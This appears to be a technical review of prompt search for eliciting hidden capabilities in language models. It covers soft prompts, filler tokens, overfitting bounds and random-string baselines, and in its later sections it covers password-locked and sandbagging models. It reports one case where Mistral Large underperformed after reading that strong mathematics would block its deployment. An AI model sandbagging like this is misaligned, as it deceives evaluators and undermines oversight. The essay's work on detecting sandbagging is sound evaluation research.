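In the coin experiment, a soft prompt did what no string of the same length could. One reason is that a vector can vary continuously, while a token must come from a fixed vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they adjusted a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive.

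This flexibility makes success with a soft prompt harder to interpret. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for an untrained Transformer with random weights. With six trained vectors, it predicted coin flips nearly as well as possible, though its performance dropped quickly beyond the 50 flips used to train the vectors. Most of that ability must have come from training the soft prompt. Bringing out a skill with a soft prompt is therefore weaker evidence that the model already had it than bringing it out with a few real tokens. In this experiment, a six-token string held six bits, while the soft prompt had 768 adjustable numbers.

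*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compares the two kinds of prompt on real language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes, to push it toward some behavior. Adding one normally requires access to the model's internals. Akar wanted to know whether a string in the prompt could have the same effect.

The behavior was answering English requests in German. Akar made the steering vector by recording a model's activations on German conversations and on their English counterparts, then averaging the difference. A version of greedy coordinate gradient then searched for a 20-token string s to place after the request x. It minimized

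Σ ‖activations with x + s − activations with x and the steering vector‖²

summed over four layers and over the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. The soft version trained 20 vectors toward the same target. Each of the 30 test requests got its own string or soft prompt. The table gives the share of replies in German, at two strengths of the steering vector being imitated:

| Model | Strength | Real tokens | Soft prompt |
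|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 97% | 70% |

At the lower strength, soft prompts did better on both models, clearly on Gemma. Part of that gap may be noise in the search, since the real-token result of 53% rose to 70% when Akar repeated it with higher numerical precision. At the higher strength, Qwen's soft prompts often produced empty replies, probably because they pushed its activations too far. With each method at its better strength, the soft prompt was ahead by three replies out of 30 on Gemma, and the string by one on Qwen. Real tokens can thus come close to soft prompts here, but only when they are found by searching over tokens. When Akar instead replaced each trained vector with the nearest real token, no replies were in German.

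The strings imitated the steering vector well, producing German 87% of the time, compared with 90% for adding the vector directly to Gemma's activations at strength 2.0. Strings placed before the request reached only 60%, and the gap in Petrov and colleagues' theory allows for this effect of position.

None of this shows an advantage over readable prompts. The obvious baseline is adding "Please answer in German", but Akar used that sentence only as a starting point for some searches and didn't report how well it works by itself. It would presumably work very well.

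Readable text also helped the search. When Akar looked for a single string that would work for many requests, the result for Gemma-2-2B succeeded on 73% of new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the string as fluent text halfway through the search, and the final string succeeded on 97%. That string also worked on every request with the larger Gemma-2-9B. The string from the ordinary search had worked on only 5% of requests with that model, though the set of requests was different. This fits the idea that a string's meaning carries over to other models better than its model-specific details do.

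### Filler tokens and extra computation

The prompts discussed so far affect what a model does by giving it information. Tokens with no content, such as a row of dots, might help by allowing more computation. A transformer processes every token through the same fixed number of layers, and each position can use the results of earlier positions. If there are dots between the question and the answer, the model can do part of the computation at each dot and use the results when it answers.

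*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use a string of dots for extra computation. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list of number pairs add up to (0, 0), counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list (0,1), (1,0), (7,3), (2,7), the last three items add up to (10, 10), so the answer is yes. A model can add two items at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third brings the total to (0, 0). A 34-million-parameter transformer trained to use the dots reached 100% on this task and 94% on a related one, while versions without dots did poorly.

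The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts, one for each dot. It didn't learn this from solutions in which each step depended on the one before, as in ordinary written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

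Later models do gain from extra text in the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), models had to answer mathematics problems without any written reasoning. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem as filler raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Placeholder Latin text had the same effect, and rows of dots did almost as well. Stating the problem five times also gave 51%.

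The results varied more between models on 600 generated arithmetic problems:

| Model | Problem once | With filler, 1 to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

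Extra positions can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points with filler and gained 15 with repeats, although both gave it more positions. The filler prompt also included a hint that the numbers were there to give the model extra space to process the problem, which could have helped. But Claude's score on the competition problems kept rising as the filler grew from 30 to 300 numbers, with the same hint each time, and the prompts with repeats didn't include the hint. Extra computation therefore seems more likely to be the reason, at least for Claude.

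For evaluators, the repeats matter more than the filler. A person can read a prompt that states the problem five times, and this prompt did about as well as filler or better on the models that clearly gained from either. It belongs in the readable baseline for any test that requires an immediate answer, where it would leave little or no advantage for meaningless tokens.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports a different effect, in which long runs of punctuation placed before the question improve performance, especially on reasoning tasks. Extra computation on the problem can't explain this, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens and so the punctuation has no access to the question, as readers pointed out in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The paper attributes the improvement to a shift in the model's activations, with fewer values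 near zero and more large ones, and obtains similar benefits by changing the activations directly. One would expect such a shift from Petrov and colleagues' equations, since any prefix takes some attention away from the question and adds its own contribution to the activations.

Written reasoning helps far more than filler. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by 6 points, while up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning raised it by 45 points, to 90.6%.

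This is because written reasoning allows more steps in sequence. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, and all the layers can build on it. Filler dots are processed in parallel, and none of them can continue a calculation past the last layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves how large the difference can be for an idealized transformer deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the string's length with written reasoning, but faster than any polynomial with dots, so even strings of moderate length could require an impractical number of dots.

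When an evaluation lets a model reason at length, the model already has thousands of extra positions and can build on its own results, so filler is unlikely to add much. Filler could still matter in a test that requires an immediate answer or cuts the output short, but letting the model reason would be the better fix in both cases.

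## When a higher score is evidence of a hidden capability

A short string can bring out a skill that a model already has, but it can hardly teach the model a new one. Even so, a higher score from a string found by search is not always evidence of a hidden skill. The score can also rise because the string happens to fit the questions used in the search, exploits the position or format of the answers, or gets around a fault in the test, such as an output limit that cuts answers short. The string may also contain the answers or a method for finding them.

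### Fitting the search questions

A string of k tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most k log₂ V bits of information. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 20 × 16.97, or about 339 bits. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so there are enough strings to give every possible answer key for 169 questions its own string. In principle, a search scored on those questions could find a string that makes a model answer all of them correctly, even a model with no knowledge of the subject. A real model is unlikely to map a different string to every key, but a search can gain a few points with only a little luck.

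The same count limits how far luck can go. Let Ŝ(z) be the model's score with string z on n search questions, and S(z) its score on all questions of that kind. For a single string chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

P(Ŝ(z) − S(z) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

A search can return any of V^k strings. The chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, V^k exp(−2nε²). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives

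ε = √((k ln V + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

With probability of at least 1 − d, no string's search score is too high by more than ε. For d = 0.05 and 20 tokens, k ln V is about 235 and ln(1/d) about 3:

| Questions | ε for one string chosen in advance | ε for any string of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With 200 search questions, even a perfect score guarantees only 23% on new questions. This bound is vacuous because random guessing would score higher. With 10,000 questions, the guaranteed score is within 11 points of the search score.

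A held-out test set avoids the problem because evaluators use it only to score the final string, after the search has ended. With 90 held-out questions, the margin is 13 points, while the search would need about 7,200 questions to guarantee the same margin. The 13-point margin holds only if the evaluators use the test set once. If they compare 20 final strings on the same 90 questions and report the best score, the margin grows to 18 points.

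For five-token strings, the union bound also requires fewer search questions than the theorem by Yu and colleagues, about 2,900 instead of 48,500 for the same guarantee. Both assume the worst case.

Overfitting is usually milder in practice, at least with readable prompts. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on held-out ones. The gap was much larger in some cases. On questions about US hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points on 25 validation questions but only 2 points, or one question, on 49 test questions. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports a search on a reasoning task that raised the score from 0.40 to 0.80 on development questions and from 0.20 to 0.50 on test questions.

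Search scores are also a poor guide to which prompt is best. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found a typical correlation of only 0.20 between a prompt's score during the search and its score on held-out questions. The prompt the search chose beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points.

Many answers can change even when the total score barely moves. In the hearsay test, GPT-4.1 Mini gained one question because seven answers became right and six became wrong, a split that could easily be chance. On a test of rewriting requests to protect privacy, ten answers became right and none became wrong. If changes were equally likely in both directions, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tries. When a quarter of the answers change, as in several of Mitra and Mahmud's comparisons, a test of 90 questions measures the difference between two prompts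 to within about 10 percentage points, and it takes about 400 questions to measure it to within 5.

### Why readable prompts get tighter guarantees

The union bound treats every string alike, although a search for readable prompts would never return most of them. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use this fact to get better guarantees. Their method comes from a family of results called PAC-Bayes. Before the search begins, a language model assigns each possible prompt a probability P(z), which is higher for more natural text. The margin for a prompt then depends on its own probability:

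ε = √((−ln P(z) + ln(n/d) + 2) / (2n − 1))

The main change is that −ln P(z) replaces k ln V. Suppose a readable prompt has 20 tokens and the language model gives each of them a probability of 1 in 20 on average. Then −ln P(z) is about 60 instead of 235, and with 10,000 search questions the margin falls from 11 points to 6. For an unreadable string with an average probability of one in a million per token, −ln P(z) is about 276 and the margin is 12 points, slightly worse than the union bound. The margin is smaller for likely prompts because there are far fewer of them than unlikely ones, which makes it less likely that any of them fits the search questions by luck.

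Akinwande and colleagues tested this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. They built the texts one token at a time, keeping whichever token most improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the resulting texts had an error rate of 2.3% on the images used in the search and 2.8% on new ones. The union bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.8% on new images, and the PAC-Bayes bound guaranteed at most 6.3%.

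Another experiment replaced some of the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell on both the search images and the test images, and the paper takes this as a sign that prompts can't fit random labels. But this is expected with a large dataset, because a prompt holds far less information than the labels. Five tokens for each of ten classes carry about 780 bits, while random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 166,000. Small search sets are a better test of overfitting. With 20 images per class, the error was 2.0% on the search images and 13.8% on new ones. Most of the prompt searches on language models used about as few examples.

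With so little data, the guarantees are weak even for readable prompts. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) improved them by first giving the language model a description of the task, which makes sensible prompts for that task more probable. The task was to recognize hate speech in online comments, with at most 160 examples to test each prompt. The best guarantee, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", was an error of at most 47%. That is barely better than a coin flip, although the prompt's actual test error was 11.2%.

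A search for accuracy alone found a much longer question about hatred or prejudice toward specific groups. Its error rate was lower than the short question's on the search examples (8.7% compared with 13.1%) but higher on the test examples (14.1% compared with 11.2%). This fits the idea that natural prompts overfit less, though it is one comparison on one dataset.

Unreadable strings can work on new questions, as RLPrompt's news strings did, but because their guarantee is weaker, a good search score is weaker evidence that they will than it would be for a short English question. A held-out test set removes this disadvantage, because its margin depends only on the number of questions.

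### Exploiting the position of the answers

Held-out questions can't expose a flaw that they share with the search questions. Suppose the right answer is A for 40% of the questions in both sets. If a string made the model always choose A, the model would score 40% on both, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Prompts can bias a model toward one answer option. In *Spurious Prompts*, readable prompts about being first made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions. Prompts that were mostly gibberish made it do so on only 57%, but even that bias could distort a score.

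To control for answer position, evaluators can ask each four-option question four times, moving the options so that the right answer appears once in every position. A model that always chooses A then scores exactly 25%. Evaluators can also count a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four positions, which would happen by random guessing for one question in 256 on average. On classification tasks, a model that always gives the same label scores no better than chance if the test set has equal numbers from each class.

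### Getting around a fault in the test

Some large gains are possible only because the original score was wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method, testing seven models on six benchmarks with 12 readable templates each. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of checking a written reply. If the model would not have begun its reply with one of the options, those probabilities may have little to do with the answer it would have given.

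On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this kind of scoring gave Gemma-2-9B between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether Gemma's written answers matched the correct ones, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Someone who had used only the worst template could have found a string that raised the score from 25% to 90% and mistaken the increase for a hidden capability.

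A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, the scoring program recognized different ways of writing the same expression, and its scores were about as steady as the judge's. People also checked 600 answers on each benchmark, and their ratings agreed closely with the judge's.

Results on individual questions can change even when the average stays steady. In the human check, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Gemma probably guessed on many of these, and a guess can change with the wording. Even when the scoring is sound, a search could collect lucky guesses on such questions.

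Refusals and unfinished answers also lower a model's score, and the short output limit in the GPQA experiment probably did too. A string that makes more of the answers usable can raise the score even if the model is no more accurate when it does answer. An evaluator could get the same gain by allowing longer answers or writing a better scoring program.

Reporting the share of usable answers separately from their accuracy helps, but it is only a partial control. The questions a model leaves unfinished tend to be harder, so a new prompt that gets it to finish more of them can lower the accuracy among finished answers. Repairing the fault and running both prompts again is safer. Mitra and Mahmud took some of these precautions. They reported two mathematics runs with an output limit of 2,048 tokens separately, and left out the few questions blocked by the model provider's filter.

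### Supplying the answer or the method

A prompt can also contain what the model was supposed to work out. To check for this problem, Mitra and Mahmud let their optimizer see the test questions as feedback. Accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those questions. Copied answers and hints are much harder to spot in gibberish than in a readable prompt, so evaluators should test the string on questions written after the search.

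An optimized string that raises a model's score on new questions may still be supplying a general method. For example, a cipher might replace each letter with the one seven places later in the alphabet. If a model can shift letters but doesn't know the distance, the words "seven places" may let it decode any new message. Its success would show that it can apply a key, but not that it could have found the key itself. A test with a different shift would show whether it can find one.

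The capacity count helps to judge how serious this risk is for a given task. A cipher key takes less than 5 bits and a short formula may take a few dozen, so 20 tokens can easily contain either, but not everything a programmer knows. A short string may therefore supply the whole solution to a task that depends on one missing fact, but if the task depends on many connected skills, most of them must come from the model.

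### Random strings as a baseline

Researchers can also compare a string found by search with strings that nobody designed. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew random tokens and put them between a text and its label, where a person would write "Answer:". Each prompt also contained one worked example. They drew 160 strings, tested them on 64 labelled texts, and measured the best one on separate test questions. They also sampled 160 ordinary phrases from a language model without telling it the task. For comparison, they tested 160 candidates from OPRO, a method in which a language model proposes new prompts after seeing how earlier ones scored.

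These are average accuracies over nine classification tasks:

| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, not selected | Best of 160 random strings | Best of 160 random phrases | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 50.5% | 46.9% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
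| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

The best random strings did nearly as well as OPRO's prompts, so OPRO's guided search added little to plain trial and selection. Random phrases did slightly better than random strings on five of the six models. Using readable text therefore didn't lower scores here, and neither did using phrases unrelated to the task. One winning phrase for sentiment was "In December, I".

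The gain over "Answer:" was 6 to 12 points on the four models without instruction training, but less than 2 points on the two with it. Likewise, PromptQuine's advantage over readable methods was largest on GPT-2, which also had no instruction training.

On the news task, the share of random strings that beat "Answer:" ranged from 21% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 71% on GPT-2 XL. "Answer:" is a weak readable baseline, so a random string that beats it may still score lower than a proper instruction.

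A gain from a random string is easier to interpret than one from a long guided search. Choosing one string out of 160 can convey at most log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits of information about the search questions, which is less than the 8 bits needed to specify the answers to four questions with four options each. If the gain persists on new questions, nearly all of it must come from the model.

Lu and colleagues also tried random strings on GSM8K, with less convincing results. Mistral 7B solved 38.3% of the problems with "Let's think step by step", 37.8% with an average random string, and 47.3% with the best of 160. But they apparently chose and scored the strings on the same problems, and the scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests they used only 64 problems. If all 160 strings were equally good and their scores varied independently, we would expect the best to reach about 54% by luck. The scores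 aren't independent, because some problems are easy or hard with any string, but chance could still explain the whole gain.

### Whether gibberish counts as a reasonable prompt

Even a gain that remains after all these controls shows that the model already had the capability only if the string didn't supply the ability itself, which is what Greenblatt and colleagues mean by a reasonable prompt.

Research on password-locked models supports accepting higher scores from gibberish prompts as evidence of a hidden capability. The researchers treat the locked skill as one the model has, even though it appears only after an arbitrary password. A person can also paste a string without understanding it, so people could use gibberish prompts to exploit a model.

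However, a long search on labelled answers resembles training. It uses thousands of scored attempts to adjust an input until the model does well, and with enough adjustable input it is almost the same as training, as it was with Genewein and colleagues' soft prompt for an untrained network. People can also easily recognize a dictionary in a prompt, but they can't inspect a meaningless string and be sure what it supplies. And a string that takes millions of graded attempts to find may be out of reach for most people until somebody shares it.

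These objections apply more to long or heavily optimized strings than to gibberish as such. Twenty random tokens picked from 160 candidates contain almost nothing about the task, whereas a page of expert advice in clear English, like the prompts that GEPA writes, may contain a good part of the method. By Greenblatt and colleagues' test, the random tokens are the more reasonable prompt. It makes more sense to judge a prompt by its length, by how much task information the search could put into it, and by whether the task has a short secret that the prompt could reveal. Readability matters mainly because it makes these things easier to check.

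### Results that would count as a real unlock

At a minimum, the optimized prompt must beat the readable baseline on held-out questions by more than the margin of error, with the same scoring program, template and output limit for both. Evaluators should also rotate the answer options, and they should run the search several times from different starting points because one good string could be luck.

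The gain should also transfer to new tasks that require the same skill. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimized prompt can still work on held-out questions from the same source but do worse on harder variants or related tasks. In Lu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the best random string for SST-2 scored 85.9% on the 64 film reviews used to select it, compared with 81.2% for "Answer:". On MR, another collection of positive and negative film reviews, the same string scored 43.8%, worse than guessing, while "Answer:" scored 82.8%. The string therefore didn't improve the model's general ability to recognize a good review.

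*Spurious Prompts* reports more encouraging transfer between two mathematics tests. Prompts selected for OLMo-3-7B on MATH500 scored 84.8% on GSM8K, compared with 77.0% for the best simple prompt. Prompts selected on GSM8K scored 37.6% on MATH500, compared with 29.0% for the best simple prompt. Transfer from a medical test to GSM8K failed, at 14.2%, perhaps partly because the medical prompts asked for an option letter and GSM8K needs a number. A fair transfer test should keep the required answer format the same or adjust it for each task. Even the successful transfer has an ordinary explanation, since both mathematics tests had the same short output limit and any prompt that shortened the answers could have helped on both.

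A stricter design separates the optimization and test tasks by topic. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimized a prompt for an agent that looks things up and writes reports, using 24 validation tasks, then tested it on 500 tasks on topics the optimizer had not seen. The average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than the one on the validation tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing among prompts with a small sample and a noisy judge. An unreadable prompt could be tested the same way, though this result is not evidence that such prompts work.

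Long correct outputs are especially strong evidence of a hidden capability. A string can raise a multiple-choice score by biasing the model toward one letter, but that kind of bias can't produce a working program. If a model given a short string writes many different long programs that pass tests the search never used, the skill must come almost entirely from the model, because the string is too short to contain the programs.

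Researchers should compare the optimized string with the best of many random strings of the same length, and with the best prompt found by a search for readable ones. Each method should get the same labelled examples and about the same total computation. Matching only the number of prompts tried would be unfair, because one attempt by an agent can take as much computation as thousands of short classifications.

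Unlike the earlier requirements, these last comparisons test whether evaluators need unreadable prompts to find an ability. Suppose an optimized string produces long, correct answers on new tasks, but a readable prompt found with the same effort does equally well. The model has the ability, and an evaluator who missed it has underestimated the model, but the evaluator didn't need an unreadable prompt to find it. If random strings do equally well, an evaluator could find the ability by trying a few hundred of them. Only an optimized string that clearly beats both would show that evaluators need to search for unreadable prompts.

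## Tests on models whose capabilities were hidden on purpose

When a prompt search finds no improvement on an ordinary model, the model may lack the skill, or the search may have missed a prompt that works. Researchers can separate these explanations by hiding a skill in a model on purpose. They know how well the model performs when the skill is available, so they can measure how much of it an elicitation method brings back:

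recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 30% locked and 80% unlocked, a method that reaches 70% regains 40 of the 50 lost points, a recovery of 80%. Recovery can slightly exceed 100% because the unlocked score has some measurement error, and because a method that involves training may also improve the skill.

### Password-locked models

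Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills by fine-tuning models on a mixture of weak and strong answers. For questions x from a task, the training set was

{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

A smaller model supplied the weak answers, and on most tasks a copy of the original model with extra training supplied the strong ones. After fine-tuning on both sets of answers, the model performs at about the smaller model's level unless the password surrounds the question.

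The usual password was a readable sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Other passwords gave almost the same results. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a random string of letters and digits. The model therefore learned to respond to one particular sentence, so arbitrary gibberish is unlikely to unlock it.

The main experiments covered four tasks:

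| Task | Locked model | Source of weak answers | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | 3,837 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | 12,500 |
| Explaining mistakes in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 |

### Unlocking by fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to bring the skills back without the password. On the tasks with long written answers, repeated training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a written solution and is easier to memorize.

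The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the demonstrations, the locked models did better than it did but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many demonstrations they got. This is a problem for evaluators when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the demonstrations.

Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. The locks may have been somewhat fragile, since training on a few of the weak answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. That effect was too small to explain the main results.

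Reinforcement learning is an option when evaluators can grade answers but can't write good ones. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on writing code and explaining mistakes, but worked much worse on mathematics. The model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the math problems that there was hardly anything to reward.

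Fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, so a lock added that way might be unusually easy to remove. To check this, the researchers trained small models with 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to digits. They locked some from the start of training and others afterward. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

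These experiments date from 2024 and used models with about 7 billion parameters. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to study sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five versions of the model, two of which underperformed without a password, and another team had to identify those two. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 points on some task without giving any information about how to solve it. A password that meets this condition is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

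The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly when they could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect internal activations, and two when they could also train the models. One correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but training also raised some of the honest models' scores, so an increase didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how well the model can perform.

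To reliably remove the sandbagging, the demonstration had to come from a test on which the model was underperforming. This limits how far the transfer between subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues found can be generalized, because the lock in their experiments covered all the subjects.

### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, which are hard to get for difficult tasks. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instead added small random numbers to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it might damage the sandbagging before it damages the skill. The method requires permission to change the weights and a way to score the answers, but no examples of good answers.

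They tested noise of many different strengths, with five random draws, and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Ordinary models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Small increases are expected because the best of several hundred noisy versions will score well partly by luck. Models instructed to underperform had ratios between about 1.2 and 10.3. A password-locked DeepSeek Math 7B reached 5.0 on GSM8K word problems, with a large standard error of 1.7. A locked Mistral 7B reached 3.1 on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

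The ratio can be high even when noise recovers little of the hidden capability. If noise raised a model's score from 2% to 10%, the ratio would be 5, even if the model could score 80% with its password. The ratios are better evidence that something is suppressing a model's performance than of how well it could perform.

Nobody had trained Mistral Large to underperform or told it to. It was instructed to do as well as possible on GSM8K problems, but while looking through files it came across a note that the developer would not deploy a model that did too well at mathematics. Its score fell, and noise raised it again, with a ratio of 1.5. In a control test, where the note was a warning against doing badly, the ratio was 1.08. Tice and colleagues report that noise restored the model's full performance, although each ratio comes from a single measurement.

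Noise has done worse in later tests on password-locked models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it failed on all eleven such models tested.

### Setting activations to their honest values

Le and colleagues' own method changes a model's activations while it runs. They first record the activations on the same questions when the model answers honestly and when it sandbags. Subtracting the average sandbagging activations from the average honest ones gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. For an activation vector h, the product h · v measures how far h lies along that direction. Grafting replaces this value with t*, the average value for honest answers:

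h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

The rest of h stays the same. A steering vector, by contrast, adds the same amount whatever the starting value.

In a locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value along v was −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers raised the value from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low at first and then rose steeply, reaching the midpoint of its rise near +31, about 61% of the way. Zero is only 29% of the way, well short of that midpoint, which helps explain why an older technique that sets the value to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy.

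Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% on multiple-choice questions across the eleven locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It matched fine-tuning without changing the weights. A selection procedure chose which layers to edit, and editing all the candidate layers did worse. The method also worked on models trained with reinforcement learning to underperform when a question looked like part of an evaluation.

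However, grafting requires access to the model's activations and a known honest reference. For the locked models, the researchers used the password to get this reference. An evaluator with the password can test the same skill without grafting, so these results don't show that grafting can find a skill when nobody knows how to make the model answer honestly.

The method could still help an evaluator who knows what honest behavior looks like on a different task. A direction calculated from school science questions also unlocked answers to WMDP questions. But directions did not transfer between models instructed to sandbag and models fine-tuned to sandbag.

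Recovery was also sometimes incomplete. On locked models that other researchers had released, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. On coding tasks, it worked on three code models but was unreliable on Qwen3-4B, a general model. It failed on models with circuit-breaking, a form of suppression that keeps disrupting the activations as the model runs.

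### Attention heads and worked examples

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that change most when it sandbags. A transformer's attention layers contain many units called heads. The researchers measured which heads' activations varied together across questions, and selected heads that lost the most connections to their usual group during sandbagging. They then switched off those heads or trained small adjustments to their output.

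They tested this on two locked versions of Mistral from the same release that Le and colleagues used, without using the password:

| Method | Change to the model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | none | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Five worked examples, selected heads off | activations | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | a few added parameters | 52.3% | 51.6% |
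| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Noise | all weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |

A readable prompt with five worked examples did about as well as the best method that changed the model. Switching off the selected heads added only about 1 point. So an unreadable string would have to beat the worked examples to show any advantage on these models.

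Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly here, given Greenblatt and colleagues' results. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues took the demonstrations from MMLU, while the Mistral models were locked on WMDP questions. In Taylor and colleagues' game, too, fine-tuning worked well only with demonstrations from the affected test.

Changing the selected heads helped more when a model had been instructed to sandbag. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% while sandbagging, 20.0% with five worked examples, and 47.1% when the selected heads were also switched off. With trained adjustments to the heads, it scored 76.8%. Worked examples alone therefore do not reliably bring out a suppressed skill, even though they worked on the locked Mistral models.

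### Could a prompt search find the password?

None of the experiments above tried prompt search on password-locked models, either by searching for token strings or by training soft prompts, and there seems to be no other published test of this kind. Password-locked models would suit such a test because researchers know that a successful prompt exists and what score it gives.

Guessing won't find the exact password because there are far too many possible strings. A search can succeed only if some wrong strings partly work, so that it can improve them step by step, or if many other strings work as well as the password.

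In Le and colleagues' locked model, accuracy stayed low until the activations had moved more than halfway to their unlocked values, so partial success may be hard to detect. A search that used only accuracy might give nearly every string the same low score, much as reinforcement learning on MATH had almost nothing to reward. A search that uses answer probabilities, such as greedy coordinate gradient, could do better if those probabilities rise earlier than accuracy does, but nobody has tested this.

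Unlocking the model should be easier with a soft prompt. The password's tokens correspond to input vectors that unlock the model, so a soft prompt with the same number of vectors in the same positions can unlock it too. It is not known whether gradient descent would find those vectors, or others that work.

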